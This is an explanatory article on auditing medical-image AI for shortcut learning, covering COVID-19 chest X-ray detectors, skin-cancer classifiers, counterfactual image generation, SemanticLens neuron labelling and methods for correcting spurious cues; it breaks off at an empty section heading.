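In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested networks on a simulated screening task with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Performance varied between hospital systems, and the networks could use the hospital where an X-ray was taken as a shortcut.

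Some invented numbers show how well this can work. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, with 300 pneumonia patients at the first and 20 at the second. A network ignores the lungs and simply ranks every image from the first hospital above every image from the second. For a cue that is either present or absent, the AUC is

$$AUC = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s - h}{2}$$

where $s$ is the share of sick patients with the cue and $h$ the share of the others. Here the cue is "first hospital", so $s$ is 300/320 and $h$ is 700/1,680, which gives an AUC of 0.76 on the pooled images. Within either hospital, the same network scores 0.5.

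### Where the COVID-19 images came from

The COVID-19 data had a more extreme version of this problem. Few hospitals had released X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so developers took positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical training set. Its positive images came from GitHub-COVID, an online collection of 408 X-rays (312 showing COVID-19) taken mostly from figures in scientific papers. Almost all its negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center.

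By the formula above, a network that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 0.9996 on this dataset. It could identify the source from any consistent difference, such as the style of the lettering or the cropping of the images. Other developers chose even less comparable sources. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, points out that most published papers took their negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A network trained on these images and on X-rays of adult COVID-19 patients could succeed by telling children from adults.

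DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second dataset that they expected to be cleaner. It combined two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, one with 96,270 negative images and the other with 1,596 positive images, both published by the same research team. But the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the collections covered different periods.

A popular remedy, training a network to ignore anything that reveals an image's source, cannot work when every positive image comes from one source. Signs of the disease then also reveal the source, so the network would have to ignore them too.

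### Scores inside and outside the training sources

Most teams had published instructions for building their networks rather than the trained networks. DeGrave and Janizek therefore designed a representative model and varied it. They audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The main model was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that several of the earlier papers had used.

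Researchers trained a COVID-19 detector on each of two chest X-ray datasets in turn and tested it on both. One network's AUC fell from 0.992 on held-out images from its training dataset to 0.76 on the other dataset. The second network's AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Since chance is 0.5, the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

The team tested two less worrying explanations for this drop. Large networks might be especially prone to learning shortcuts, but a smaller network and a logistic regression on general image features showed a similar gap. The two datasets might also define COVID-19 differently, because X-rays in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the team counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

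An ordinary external test would therefore have revealed that something was wrong, but not which cues were to blame.

### What the heatmaps highlighted

To make heatmaps, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a method that compares an X-ray $x$ with many reference images $x'$. The value of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

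where $f$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two images in the proportion $\alpha$, measures how strongly the output reacts to the pixel, and multiplies this by the difference between the two images at that pixel. It then averages over many references and blends. For the invented railway detector, with empty open track as the reference, a person on a platform would get a value of 1 and the platform edge a value of 3.

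The references were COVID-negative training images, so the heatmap shows what made the network's output for an X-ray differ from its output for a typical negative one. To check faithfulness, the team took 100 X-rays that the network had classified as negative and replaced the top 10% of pixels with pixels from an average COVID-19 image. This changed the output more than replacing random pixels did.

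Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, so the networks may have learned something about the disease. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. Others highlighted arrows that authors had drawn on figures for their papers. In one positive X-ray the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another the only bright area was the diaphragm.

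Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, but both look different depending on the patient's position and the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam usually passes from back to front (PA), but staff take the image from front to back (AP) if the patient is too ill to get into position. In the Spanish data, 58.1% of the positive images were AP, compared with 4.7% of the negative ones.

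### Generated images and manual edits

The team next looked for cues that the heatmaps might have missed. They used a method called CycleGAN to train two image generators. One makes a negative X-ray resemble those in the positive collection, and the other does the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators to reproduce every visible difference between the collections. Training also penalizes the generators if an image does not return to its original form after passing through both, which discourages changes to the patient's anatomy.

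When turning negative images into positive ones, the generators made the lungs more opaque, which is a real sign of COVID-19. They also added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness along the image borders.

These images show how the two collections differ, but not necessarily what the audited networks relied on, because the generators never used the networks' outputs. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues ran the generated images through the networks, which usually switched to the opposite diagnosis. This shows that the generators had changed most of what the networks relied on. But they had changed the lungs, markers and borders all at once, so the switch does not show how much each one mattered. Some of the same authors later used generated images in an audit of skin-cancer classifiers.

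To test the cues separately, the team edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and in another negative X-ray they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images. The network outputs log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The table converts these to probabilities.

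| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray given the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray given the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative X-ray with the shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, they made 1,000 random edits of the same size for each case. None of the random edits lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did. For each of the two negative X-rays, only four random edits raised the score more than the deliberate edit did.

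Editing a marker unrelated to the patient's lungs raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 for one X-ray from near zero to about 50%. None of the three edits moved a prediction across 50%, as one would expect if the network relied on several shortcuts and removing one left the others in place. Because these figures come from individual images, they show that the markers can have a large effect but not how often they do.

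### When the external data share the shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues showed that a network can do well on X-rays from a new hospital by using a shortcut it learned in training, if the new hospital's data contain the same shortcut. It is therefore unsafe to treat a good external test as proof that the network has learned to recognize the disease, as developers often do.

A hypothetical network predicts COVID-19 if an X-ray is anteroposterior (AP) and checks nothing else. Both hospitals in this example take AP images of their sickest patients.

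| Test images | AP among COVID-19 patients | AP among other patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Second hospital | 70% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Second hospital, AP images only | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

The third row shows that the network has learned nothing about the disease. A developer who saw only the first two rows might think it had just lost a little accuracy in a new setting, as most networks do. The third test doesn't require an explanation method, but developers must first suspect that the beam direction is affecting the results, and a heatmap that highlights the outline of the heart gives them a reason to.

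To see whether this could happen with their own data, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict the beam direction and the patient's sex. These networks had AUCs of 0.949 or higher on external images, so both properties are easy to recognise at a new hospital. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. The team concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their COVID-19 detectors' performance.

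The general argument is sound, but the team's figures suggest that neither beam direction nor sex explains much of the remaining external AUC. AP images were more common among the Spanish positives than among the negatives, but less common in GitHub-COVID (26%) than in the NIH collection (40%). A network that learned this cue from one dataset would do worse on the other. Sex could help on both, because women made up a smaller share of the COVID-19 collection in each, but the difference was only about 8 percentage points. By the formula for a single cue, that gives an AUC of just 0.54. Positioning may contribute more, but nobody measured how much.

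### Positive and negative images from the same hospitals

DeGrave and Janizek advised developers to collect both positive and negative images at every participating hospital. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, had data much closer to this ideal. They retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations, 8,337 of them positive, from 25 British hospitals. They then tested the models on unseen images from the same national database, on 11,204 images from Leeds and on 852 from Granada in Spain.

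Many of the original papers reported AUCs above 0.90. The best design in the benchmark, Xception Net, scored 0.75 on the national database, 0.78 in Leeds and 0.71 in Granada. Performance hardly changed between British hospitals, but it was far below the 0.99 that DeGrave and colleagues measured on held-out images from mixed sources. The patients were also different and often had other lung diseases, so the shortcuts may not explain the whole gap.

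Heatmaps for Xception Net's correct positive predictions showed both sound and doubtful cues. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs, where COVID-19 often shows, and the edges of the heart. A finer-grained gradient method also highlighted annotations and support devices, such as breathing tubes and heart monitor wires. A breathing tube shows that the patient is very ill, but not that the illness is COVID-19. Harkness and colleagues did not edit devices out of the images, so their evidence that the network used the devices is weaker than the evidence from the swapped markers.

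Developers often crop X-rays to the lungs to remove such cues. Harkness and colleagues tried this with the three best designs and found slightly lower performance in Leeds. They suggest that the networks had lost useful shortcuts outside the lungs. Cropping doesn't remove tubes and wires that cross the chest, or the effects of beam direction. In the training data, 83% of positive images were AP, compared with 65% of negative ones, and the cropped version of Xception Net raised more false alarms on AP images than the uncropped version did. Cropping also can't remove a property such as overall contrast, which isn't confined to one part of the image. Planted-shortcut experiments and the masking study *Mask of Truth* address this problem.

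*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a network so that its heatmaps resemble outlines of the lungs, and reports that the network's attention became more focused on the lungs. The same limit applies to this repair, because a network can respond to a breathing tube inside that outline. An auditor also has less reason to trust a heatmap that the network was trained to produce, and would need to test the network on edited images to learn whether the cues it uses had changed.

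Harkness and colleagues found the most serious fault in the benchmark without heatmaps. When they removed patients with other kinds of pneumonia from a subset of the Leeds data, Xception Net's AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. The network had often misclassified other pneumonia as COVID-19. A heatmap would highlight the lungs in either case and look reasonable. In the Granada data, the network also missed about 94% of the cases that radiologists graded as mild and 33% of the severe ones.

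### Adding a disease to an X-ray

An auditor can test for this kind of confusion directly by adding one disease to a healthy patient's X-ray and checking whether predictions for other diseases rise. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built *RoentMod* to do this. The user supplies an X-ray and a short text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass". RoentMod adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. It combines the weights of an existing X-ray generator with a public image-editing system, so it needs no further training. Each image takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

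A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist checked 800 edited images covering eight conditions and judged 93% to be realistic. Six of the conditions appeared in 89% to 99% of the images where they were requested. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the team dropped them from the later experiments.

The team then edited X-rays with no recorded disease and ran them through four existing models that each predict many conditions. Adding one condition changed the predictions for all the others in every model. In ElixrB, a large general-purpose X-ray model, the predictions for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose most, by 58 to 75 percentile points. In Ark+, the least affected model, an added lung mass raised every other prediction by 20 to 58 points.

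Some of these rises may be correct, because RoentMod sometimes adds conditions that the user did not request. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images with added fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those with other added conditions. Higher predictions for hernia after an edit that added fluid are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that the models treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease.

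To correct this, Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on the NIH X-rays and edited copies of them. The table compares its AUC with that of a public model trained only on real NIH images. PadChest, a Spanish collection, is the external test set.

| Condition | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
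| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains on PadChest were much smaller, except for hernia, and pneumonia detection hardly improved. Some of the improvement may also come from other differences in how the two models were trained. Adding one condition now had much less effect on the predictions for others, which is more direct evidence than the gains.

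The repair created a new fault. Each edited image had exactly one added condition, so the new model learned that diseases rarely occur together, and it tended to underestimate one condition when another was present. Many hospital patients have several conditions, so this could lead to missed diagnoses. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several conditions to some of the training images.

### Research models, not hospital products

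Auditors found all these faults in research models, before any of the audited versions had guided a patient's treatment. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening task, DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt networks from published instructions, and Harkness and colleagues retrained published designs on past records. Cooke and colleagues tested models that anyone can download. The Allen School (2021), where DeGrave and his co-authors worked, therefore wrote that diagnostic errors could happen if hospitals deployed such models.

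The audits do not show whether products already in hospitals had the same faults. A hospital could check by swapping the markers on a few dozen of its own X-rays and comparing the product's outputs before and after. This requires access to the product but not to its weights.

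## Skin-cancer classifiers checked against dermatologists' criteria

In the chest X-ray audits, the auditors had no written list of acceptable cues, so they relied on what radiologists normally look for. Dermatologists have such a list for melanoma, the most deadly form of skin cancer. Under the ABCDE rule, they look for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and evolution (change over time).

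DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes earlier dermatology systems in which programmers wrote the ABCDE rule or a similar checklist directly into the software. Nobody writes the rule into a neural network, but an auditor can still use it as a specification by working out how the melanoma score should change when someone edits each sign on the checklist out of a photograph.

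In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) turned the rule into visual concepts for an audit. The table's last column adds an edit that could test each sign.

| Letter | Sign | Concept in the SemanticLens audit | Edit that should lower the melanoma score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asymmetry | Asymmetric lesion | Replace one half of the lesion with a mirror image of the other |
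| B | Border | Ragged border | Smooth the outline |
| C | Colour | Blue-white veil (a hazy patch) | Give the lesion one even colour |
| D | Diameter | Large lesion | Shrink the lesion but not the ruler beside it |
| E | Evolving | Crusty surface | None, because one photograph cannot show change |

A crusty surface is only a proxy for change, since a lesion can be crusty without having changed recently. Diameter is also hard to judge from an image, because a small mole photographed from close up fills as much of the frame as a large one photographed from further away. A ruler in the image provides the scale the network needs, but the network may rely on the ruler's presence instead of using it to measure the lesion, because rulers often appear beside malignant lesions in the training data.

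The specification also needs a list of cues that should not affect the classifier's output. Dreyer and colleagues listed hairs, band-aids, reddish skin, rulers, dark image corners and pen marks on the skin.

### Counterfactual images for five classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). The peer-reviewed version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

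Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), were public phone apps. The team extracted the networks from the apps' Android installation files, so it didn't need the developers' cooperation. A third, ModelDerm 2018, was an academic model that anyone could download. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* reports that a later version won approval for use in Europe. Its developers declined to share that version because they planned to sell it.

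The other two, DeepDerm and SIIM-ISIC, were research models. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier. The team trained SIIM-ISIC to stand in for the winner of a public competition, using three networks because the winner's 90 were too many to audit.

The team tested how well each classifier could tell melanomas from lookalikes such as benign moles. None performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford's clinics, which were not in their training data. The photographs included rare conditions and a wide range of skin tones, and doctors had found all the lesions worrying enough to biopsy, so the low scores had several possible causes.

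To find out what the classifiers relied on, the team trained a separate image generator $G$ for each one. The generator receives a photograph $x$ and a target $c$ from 0 to 9, and has to produce a copy for which the classifier $f$ gives a matching output:

$$f(G(x,c)) \approx \frac{c}{10} + 0.05$$

A target of 0 therefore means a melanoma score of about 0.05, and a target of 9 means about 0.95. As in the chest X-ray audit, the copy must also look real, and the generator must be able to turn it back into something close to the original.

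These generators learn from the output of the audited classifier, unlike the chest X-ray generators. An earlier version of the method encouraged each copy to resemble real photographs that the classifier had scored the same way. If many of those photographs contained rulers, the generator might learn to add rulers even if the classifier ignored them. DeGrave and colleagues therefore changed the method so that a copy only has to resemble real photographs in general.

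The researchers used a generator to make two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant, and compared the versions with each other. If the generator blurs everything slightly, both versions are blurred, so the blur doesn't count as a difference.

### How dermatologists described the changes

Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible flaws. The final set had 100 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 92 taken with ordinary cameras. Pairing each photograph with each of five classifiers gave 960 pairs.

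For each pair, the dermatologists said which copy looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they saw. They did not know which classifier the pair came from or which copy that classifier had labeled malignant. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and for the rest they chose mostly from a list compiled from those descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each dermatologist around 24 hours.

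The team called an attribute a sign of malignancy for a classifier if the dermatologists saw more of it in the malignant copy at least twice as often as in the benign one. If they recorded a darker lesion 60 times in the malignant copy and 10 times in the benign one, the ratio would be 6, so the classifier would be treating a dark lesion as a sign of melanoma. The count does not show how strongly the attribute affects the score, because it also depends on how common the attribute is, how easily the generator can change it and how easily a person can see it.

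| Classifier | Sound cues | Doubtful or unsound cues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Darker lesion, atypical pigment network | Pinker skin counted as benign |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Darker lesion and uneven border in ordinary photographs | Darker lesion counted as benign in dermatoscope images; skin grooves counted as benign |
| Scanoma | Darker lesion, atypical pigment network | Pinker skin counted as malignant; skin grooves counted as benign |
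| SSCD | Darker lesion, atypical pigment network | Darker surrounding skin counted as malignant |
| SIIM-ISIC | Darker lesion, blue-white veil | Darker surrounding skin counted as malignant; sensitive to dark images and cool colours |

In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin shifted all five classifiers' predictions towards malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC. In dermatoscope images, hair usually shifted predictions towards benign.

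All five classifiers relied heavily on the colour of the lesion, and a greater number of colours usually counted towards melanoma, in line with the ABCDE rule. There is less evidence that they used the rule's other criteria. ModelDerm used uneven borders, but DeGrave and colleagues do not include asymmetry among the attributes they discuss. This does not show that the classifiers ignore asymmetry, because the generators had to keep each copy close to the original, and recolouring a lesion may have been easier than reshaping it.

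ModelDerm, which was trained only on ordinary photographs, treated darker lesions in dermatoscope images as less likely to be melanoma, the opposite of how dermatologists use this cue. It missed one melanoma but correctly classified an altered copy of the image with a lighter lesion, redder skin and less hair.

Some other errors were more reasonable. Scanoma classified a benign lesion as malignant partly because the lesion was dark and had an atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team would have wanted a biopsy too. Another false alarm is much harder to defend, because it was based partly on the lack of prominent grooves in the surrounding skin.

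### Checking the colour of the skin

The copies in a pair usually differ in several ways at once, so DeGrave and colleagues also tested colour alone. They shifted the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope images by set amounts and recorded each classifier's output.

DeepDerm gave pinker images lower melanoma scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest change for any colour was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large could alter the result for a borderline lesion, and a different lamp or camera setting could cause a similar shift in colour.

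The team could not test hair or pigment networks in the same way, because no available technique could reliably change one of them without changing anything else. DeGrave's thesis cites an earlier study that tested another cue, surgical ink, more cleanly because it did not rely on image editing. The investigators put ink on patients' skin and found that the output of a skin-cancer system approved in Europe changed afterward.

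The finding about darker surrounding skin is the most worrying for patients but the hardest to interpret. The darkening may represent darker skin, a shadow or an underexposed photograph, and it is unclear from the images which. People with dark skin will get more false alarms if the classifier responds to skin tone. They may still get worse results if it responds to lighting, because manufacturers have often designed cameras to reproduce light skin well.

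Ordinary testing could have revealed the colour problem if someone had thought to vary the colour. A heatmap would have helped little because a pink tint covers the whole image. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, told the Allen School that heatmaps are poorly suited to dermatology because the important attributes overlap and appear as textures and tones. The team did not repair any of the classifiers. More recent work applies counterfactual images to other types of medical images, including tissue samples in Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*.

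### Searching a network by text

Few developers can ask two dermatologists for 24 hours of work every time they retrain a network. SemanticLens, a method by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, does most of the describing with a second neural network trained to match images with text.

The method first finds the images that most strongly activate each component, usually a single neuron. In tests on everyday photographs, 30 images per neuron were enough. The method then crops each image to the part that activated the neuron, so that a neuron that responds to rulers is not described by the moles next to them.

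The second network, called a foundation model, turns each cropped image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. SemanticLens averages these lists to get one vector per neuron:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of cropped images for neuron $k$, and $F$ is the foundation model. The model can also turn text into a vector of the same kind, so an auditor can type "ruler" and get the neurons whose vectors point in the most similar direction.

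The auditor then writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. The neuron's score for each list is its best match, after subtracting its similarity $s$ to an empty description $\vartheta_0$:

$$a_k = \max_{v}\big[s(\vartheta_v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k)\big]$$

Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.34 to "blue-white veil", 0.12 to "ruler" and 0.20 to the empty description, and no better match on either list. Its valid score is 0.14 and its spurious score is −0.08, so it goes into the valid group. If both scores were negative, the neuron would be classed as unexpected, and a person would have to look at its images. SemanticLens also uses relevance propagation to measure how much each neuron contributes to the output, because a ruler neuron that hardly affects the diagnosis does not need urgent attention.

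Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a VGG-16 network trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection of dermatoscope images. They used a foundation model trained on skin lesions for the descriptions. The network had learned some concepts a dermatologist would approve of, including blue-white veils and irregular streaks for melanoma and regular borders for benign lesions. It also had neurons for red skin, blue band-aids and the scale bars on rulers. Red skin and band-aids contributed strongly to the "not melanoma" output, so the network could miss a melanoma on reddened skin. The ruler neuron contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

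This resembles DeepDerm's tendency to treat pink skin as a sign that a lesion is benign. Both networks learned from ISIC images, so the cue may come from that collection, although nobody has traced it there.

### Two repairs and what happened to them

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they switched off the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the layer, that they had labelled as spurious. In the second, they removed training images with the artefacts, pasted artefacts at random onto the rest so that the artefacts no longer predicted anything, and retrained the network.

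Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on test images without artefacts. The share of melanomas classified correctly rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. On this evidence, a developer would probably switch off neurons rather than retrain, because it takes much less computation.

In the next test, the team pasted rulers and band-aids from real photographs onto some clean test images and gave others a reddish tint. On tinted images without melanoma, the network with 40 neurons switched off still lost over 20% in accuracy, probably because the other neurons had kept enough information about redness to affect the diagnosis. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect of the artefacts.

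A test on images without the artefact could not have revealed this difference. Anyone who claims to have repaired a shortcut should add the cue to the test images and show that the outputs stay the same.

### The comparison with an aeroplane

Dreyer and colleagues want developers to be able to check a network the way engineers check an aeroplane, where each part has a known purpose. They describe SemanticLens as a way to narrow the "trust gap" between networks and aeroplanes.

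A developer with labelled neurons can find one that responds to rulers before it causes a wrong diagnosis, much as an engineer can inspect a wheel without flying the aeroplane. The comparison is limited because engineers decide what a wheel is for before they build it, while SemanticLens infers a neuron's purpose afterwards, from the images that activate it most. A neuron that responds strongly to band-aids might also respond weakly to many other things, and those weaker responses could still affect the diagnosis.

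The failed repair is further evidence that the comparison with aeroplanes has limits. Aeroplane designers know where the backup parts are, but when Dreyer and colleagues removed the neurons labelled as spurious, they did not know which other neurons could do the same work. The labels are also only as reliable as the foundation model that assigns them, which is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands.

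A classifier can also misuse a feature that the auditor has labeled correctly. An auditor who found a neuron for dark pigment in ModelDerm would place it in the valid group, even though dark pigment lowered the melanoma score in dermatoscope images. To catch this error, the auditor has to check whether each neuron raises or lowers the score, as well as by how much.

Engineers test an assembled aeroplane as well as its parts, and the network also needs to be tested as a whole. SemanticLens is best seen as a quick way to decide which edits to try first.

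### From one suspicious image to a corrected network

Reveal2Revise is a cycle for finding and repairing shortcuts. Its original version dealt mainly with repair. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) added tools for locating the affected images, because many repair methods depend on knowing which images contain the artefact and sometimes where it appears in them.

The cycle starts with a search for unusual groups of explanations or neurons. The search used SpRAy, the grouping method from the horse study, on both input heatmaps and relevance inside the network. Input heatmaps were enough to group photographs with a black circle around the lesion, since the circle is always in the same place. Rulers appear in different places, so only the internal relevance grouped the photographs that contained them. A person still has to decide whether a group reflects a shortcut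 or a rare but valid sign.

From a few confirmed examples, the method fits a direction $h$ in the network's activations that represents the artefact, as TCAV does for a concept. Each remaining image gets a score:

$$s = h^{\top}a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ contains the image's activations in one layer. A person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects their labels and fits the direction again. This uncovered photographs with rulers and X-rays with pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. The choice of layer matters. In one network, the AUC for finding pacemakers was 0.70 in an early layer and 0.98 in a later one.

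The method locates the artefact within an image by making a heatmap of the score $s$ instead of the diagnosis. For the black circle, these heatmaps showed that the networks used only its edge.

Pahde and colleagues tested the cycle on three image collections and one set of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They inserted one artefact into a single class in each dataset. They also studied artefacts that occurred naturally in the images.

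| Data | Size | Planted artefact | Natural artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 (skin) | 25,331 images | Black circle in 20% of melanomas | Rulers, band-aids, pen marks, reflections |
| HyperKvasir (digestive tract) | 10,662 images | Timestamp in 10% of images showing disease | Insertion tubes |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 28,878 images | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart | Pacemakers |
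| PTB-XL (ECGs) | 21,837 recordings | Flat signal for one second in 50% of recordings with a thickened heart muscle | None studied |

For the images, they used two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer. A one-dimensional version of ResNet50 handled the ECGs.

### Four ways to correct the network

The simplest correction to describe is a penalty during further training. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) needs a mask $m$ that marks the artefact, and adds a penalty whenever the output reacts to pixels inside the mask:

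$$L_{RRR} = \big(\nabla_x \log f(x) \circ m\big)^2$$

This works for a timestamp but not for brightness, which covers the whole image. RR-ClArC applies a similar penalty inside the network, along the artefact's direction $h$, so it doesn't need a mask.

P-ClArC requires no further training. It subtracts part of the artefact direction from the activations each time the network runs:

$$a'(x) = a(x) - \lambda(x)\,h$$

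The amount $\lambda(x)$ can be set so that the artefact score falls to its average for clean images, but the subtraction can also weaken other signals. As an invented example, suppose one neuron responds to irregular borders and another to rulers, with activations of 2 and 3. If the artefact direction is $h = (0.6, 0.8)$, the artefact score is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$. To reduce it to a clean average of 1.6, the method subtracts $2h = (1.2, 1.6)$, which leaves activations of 0.8 and 1.4. This removes about half of the ruler signal, but also 60% of the border signal, because the direction mixes the two. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". A reactive version, rP-ClArC, limits the damage by applying the subtraction only when a condition holds, for example when the artefact seems to be present.

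The table gives the accuracy of ResNet50 before and after the reactive correction. For the last two columns, the team added the artefact to test images from every class.

| Planted artefact | Clean images, before | Clean images, after | Artefact added, before | Artefact added, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle (skin) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Timestamp (digestive tract) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
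| Brightness (chest X-rays) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The correction almost removed the effect of the timestamp and the brightness, but the skin-lesion network still made far more errors when the circle was present. RR-ClArC did better on ResNet50, bringing accuracy close to that on clean images for all three artefacts.

No correction method was best in every case, so a developer has to try several. On VGG16, RRR worked best for the timestamp, while P-ClArC sharply reduced accuracy on clean X-rays when it removed the brightness cue. The transformers improved only somewhat.

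An ordinary test would not have exposed the planted shortcuts, because its images would contain them too. The before-and-after figures all come from planted artefacts, where the team knew exactly what to remove. Natural artefacts are probably harder to remove, because a pen mark can overlap the lesion and redness may be part of the disease. The SemanticLens repair adds useful evidence because it dealt with natural artefacts, and there only retraining worked well.

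### Sound cues that doctors do not list

The specification so far lists cues that the network should use and cues that it should not. Some attributes in the five-classifier audit do not clearly belong on either list. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can reflect age or years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma. Hair and skin grooves may show which part of the body is in the photograph. None of these is in the ABCDE rule, but DeGrave and colleagues describe their medical relevance as debatable.

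An invented example shows what a strict auditor might lose by barring a network from using brown spots. A patient's lesion by itself suggests a 20% chance of melanoma, or odds of 1 to 4. The patient also has brown spots, which appear on 40% of patients with melanoma and 20% of other patients. Within each group, the spots are unrelated to the lesion's appearance, so they double the odds to 1 to 2, a 33% chance. If the clinic takes a biopsy whenever the chance is above 25%, this patient should have one, but a network that ignores the spots will leave the estimate at 20% and won't recommend it.

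Using the spots can also make the network overestimate the chance of cancer. In a clinic where most patients are older, spots may be equally common in both groups. The true chance is then still 20%, but the network outputs 33%, which leads to unnecessary biopsies. Shortcuts have the same weakness, even though the spots were a sound cue where the network learned to use them.

The dermatologist also can no longer check the network's reason. If she knows about the patient's sun exposure and doubles the odds herself, without realising that the network has already done so, she counts the same evidence twice and ends up at 1 to 1, or 50%. If the network had used a cue from the ABCDE rule, she could look at the lesion and see that they were both using the same sign.

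Scanoma agreed with dermatologists most often about which copy looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma, so agreement with dermatologists does not guarantee accuracy. DeGrave's thesis mentions networks that can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult. Classifiers may therefore have discovered some real cues that doctors do not list.

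An auditor could put such cues on a third list and require separate evidence for each. For brown spots, the developer would have to show that they still predict melanoma at other clinics and among patients of the same age. A pink tint from a lamp would fail because it is unrelated to the disease. If the spots passed, the developer could give the network the patient's age and sun exposure as separate inputs. The network would then have less need to infer them from the skin, and the dermatologist would know that the score already included them.

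## Experiments that plant a shortcut and test whether explanations reveal it

DeGrave and colleagues found shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors but could not know whether they had missed any, because nobody has a full list of the cues a network has learned from ordinary data. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. The experimenter adds a known cue to the training images of one class, trains one network on those images and another on unaltered ones, and checks whether explanations distinguish the two networks. Pahde and colleagues planted cues mainly to test repairs, but the same design can test explanation methods.

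In these experiments, explanation methods work much better for confirming a shortcut the auditor already suspects, such as a network's reliance on a hospital's tag, than for discovering one the auditor doesn't suspect.

### Two earlier tests of heatmaps

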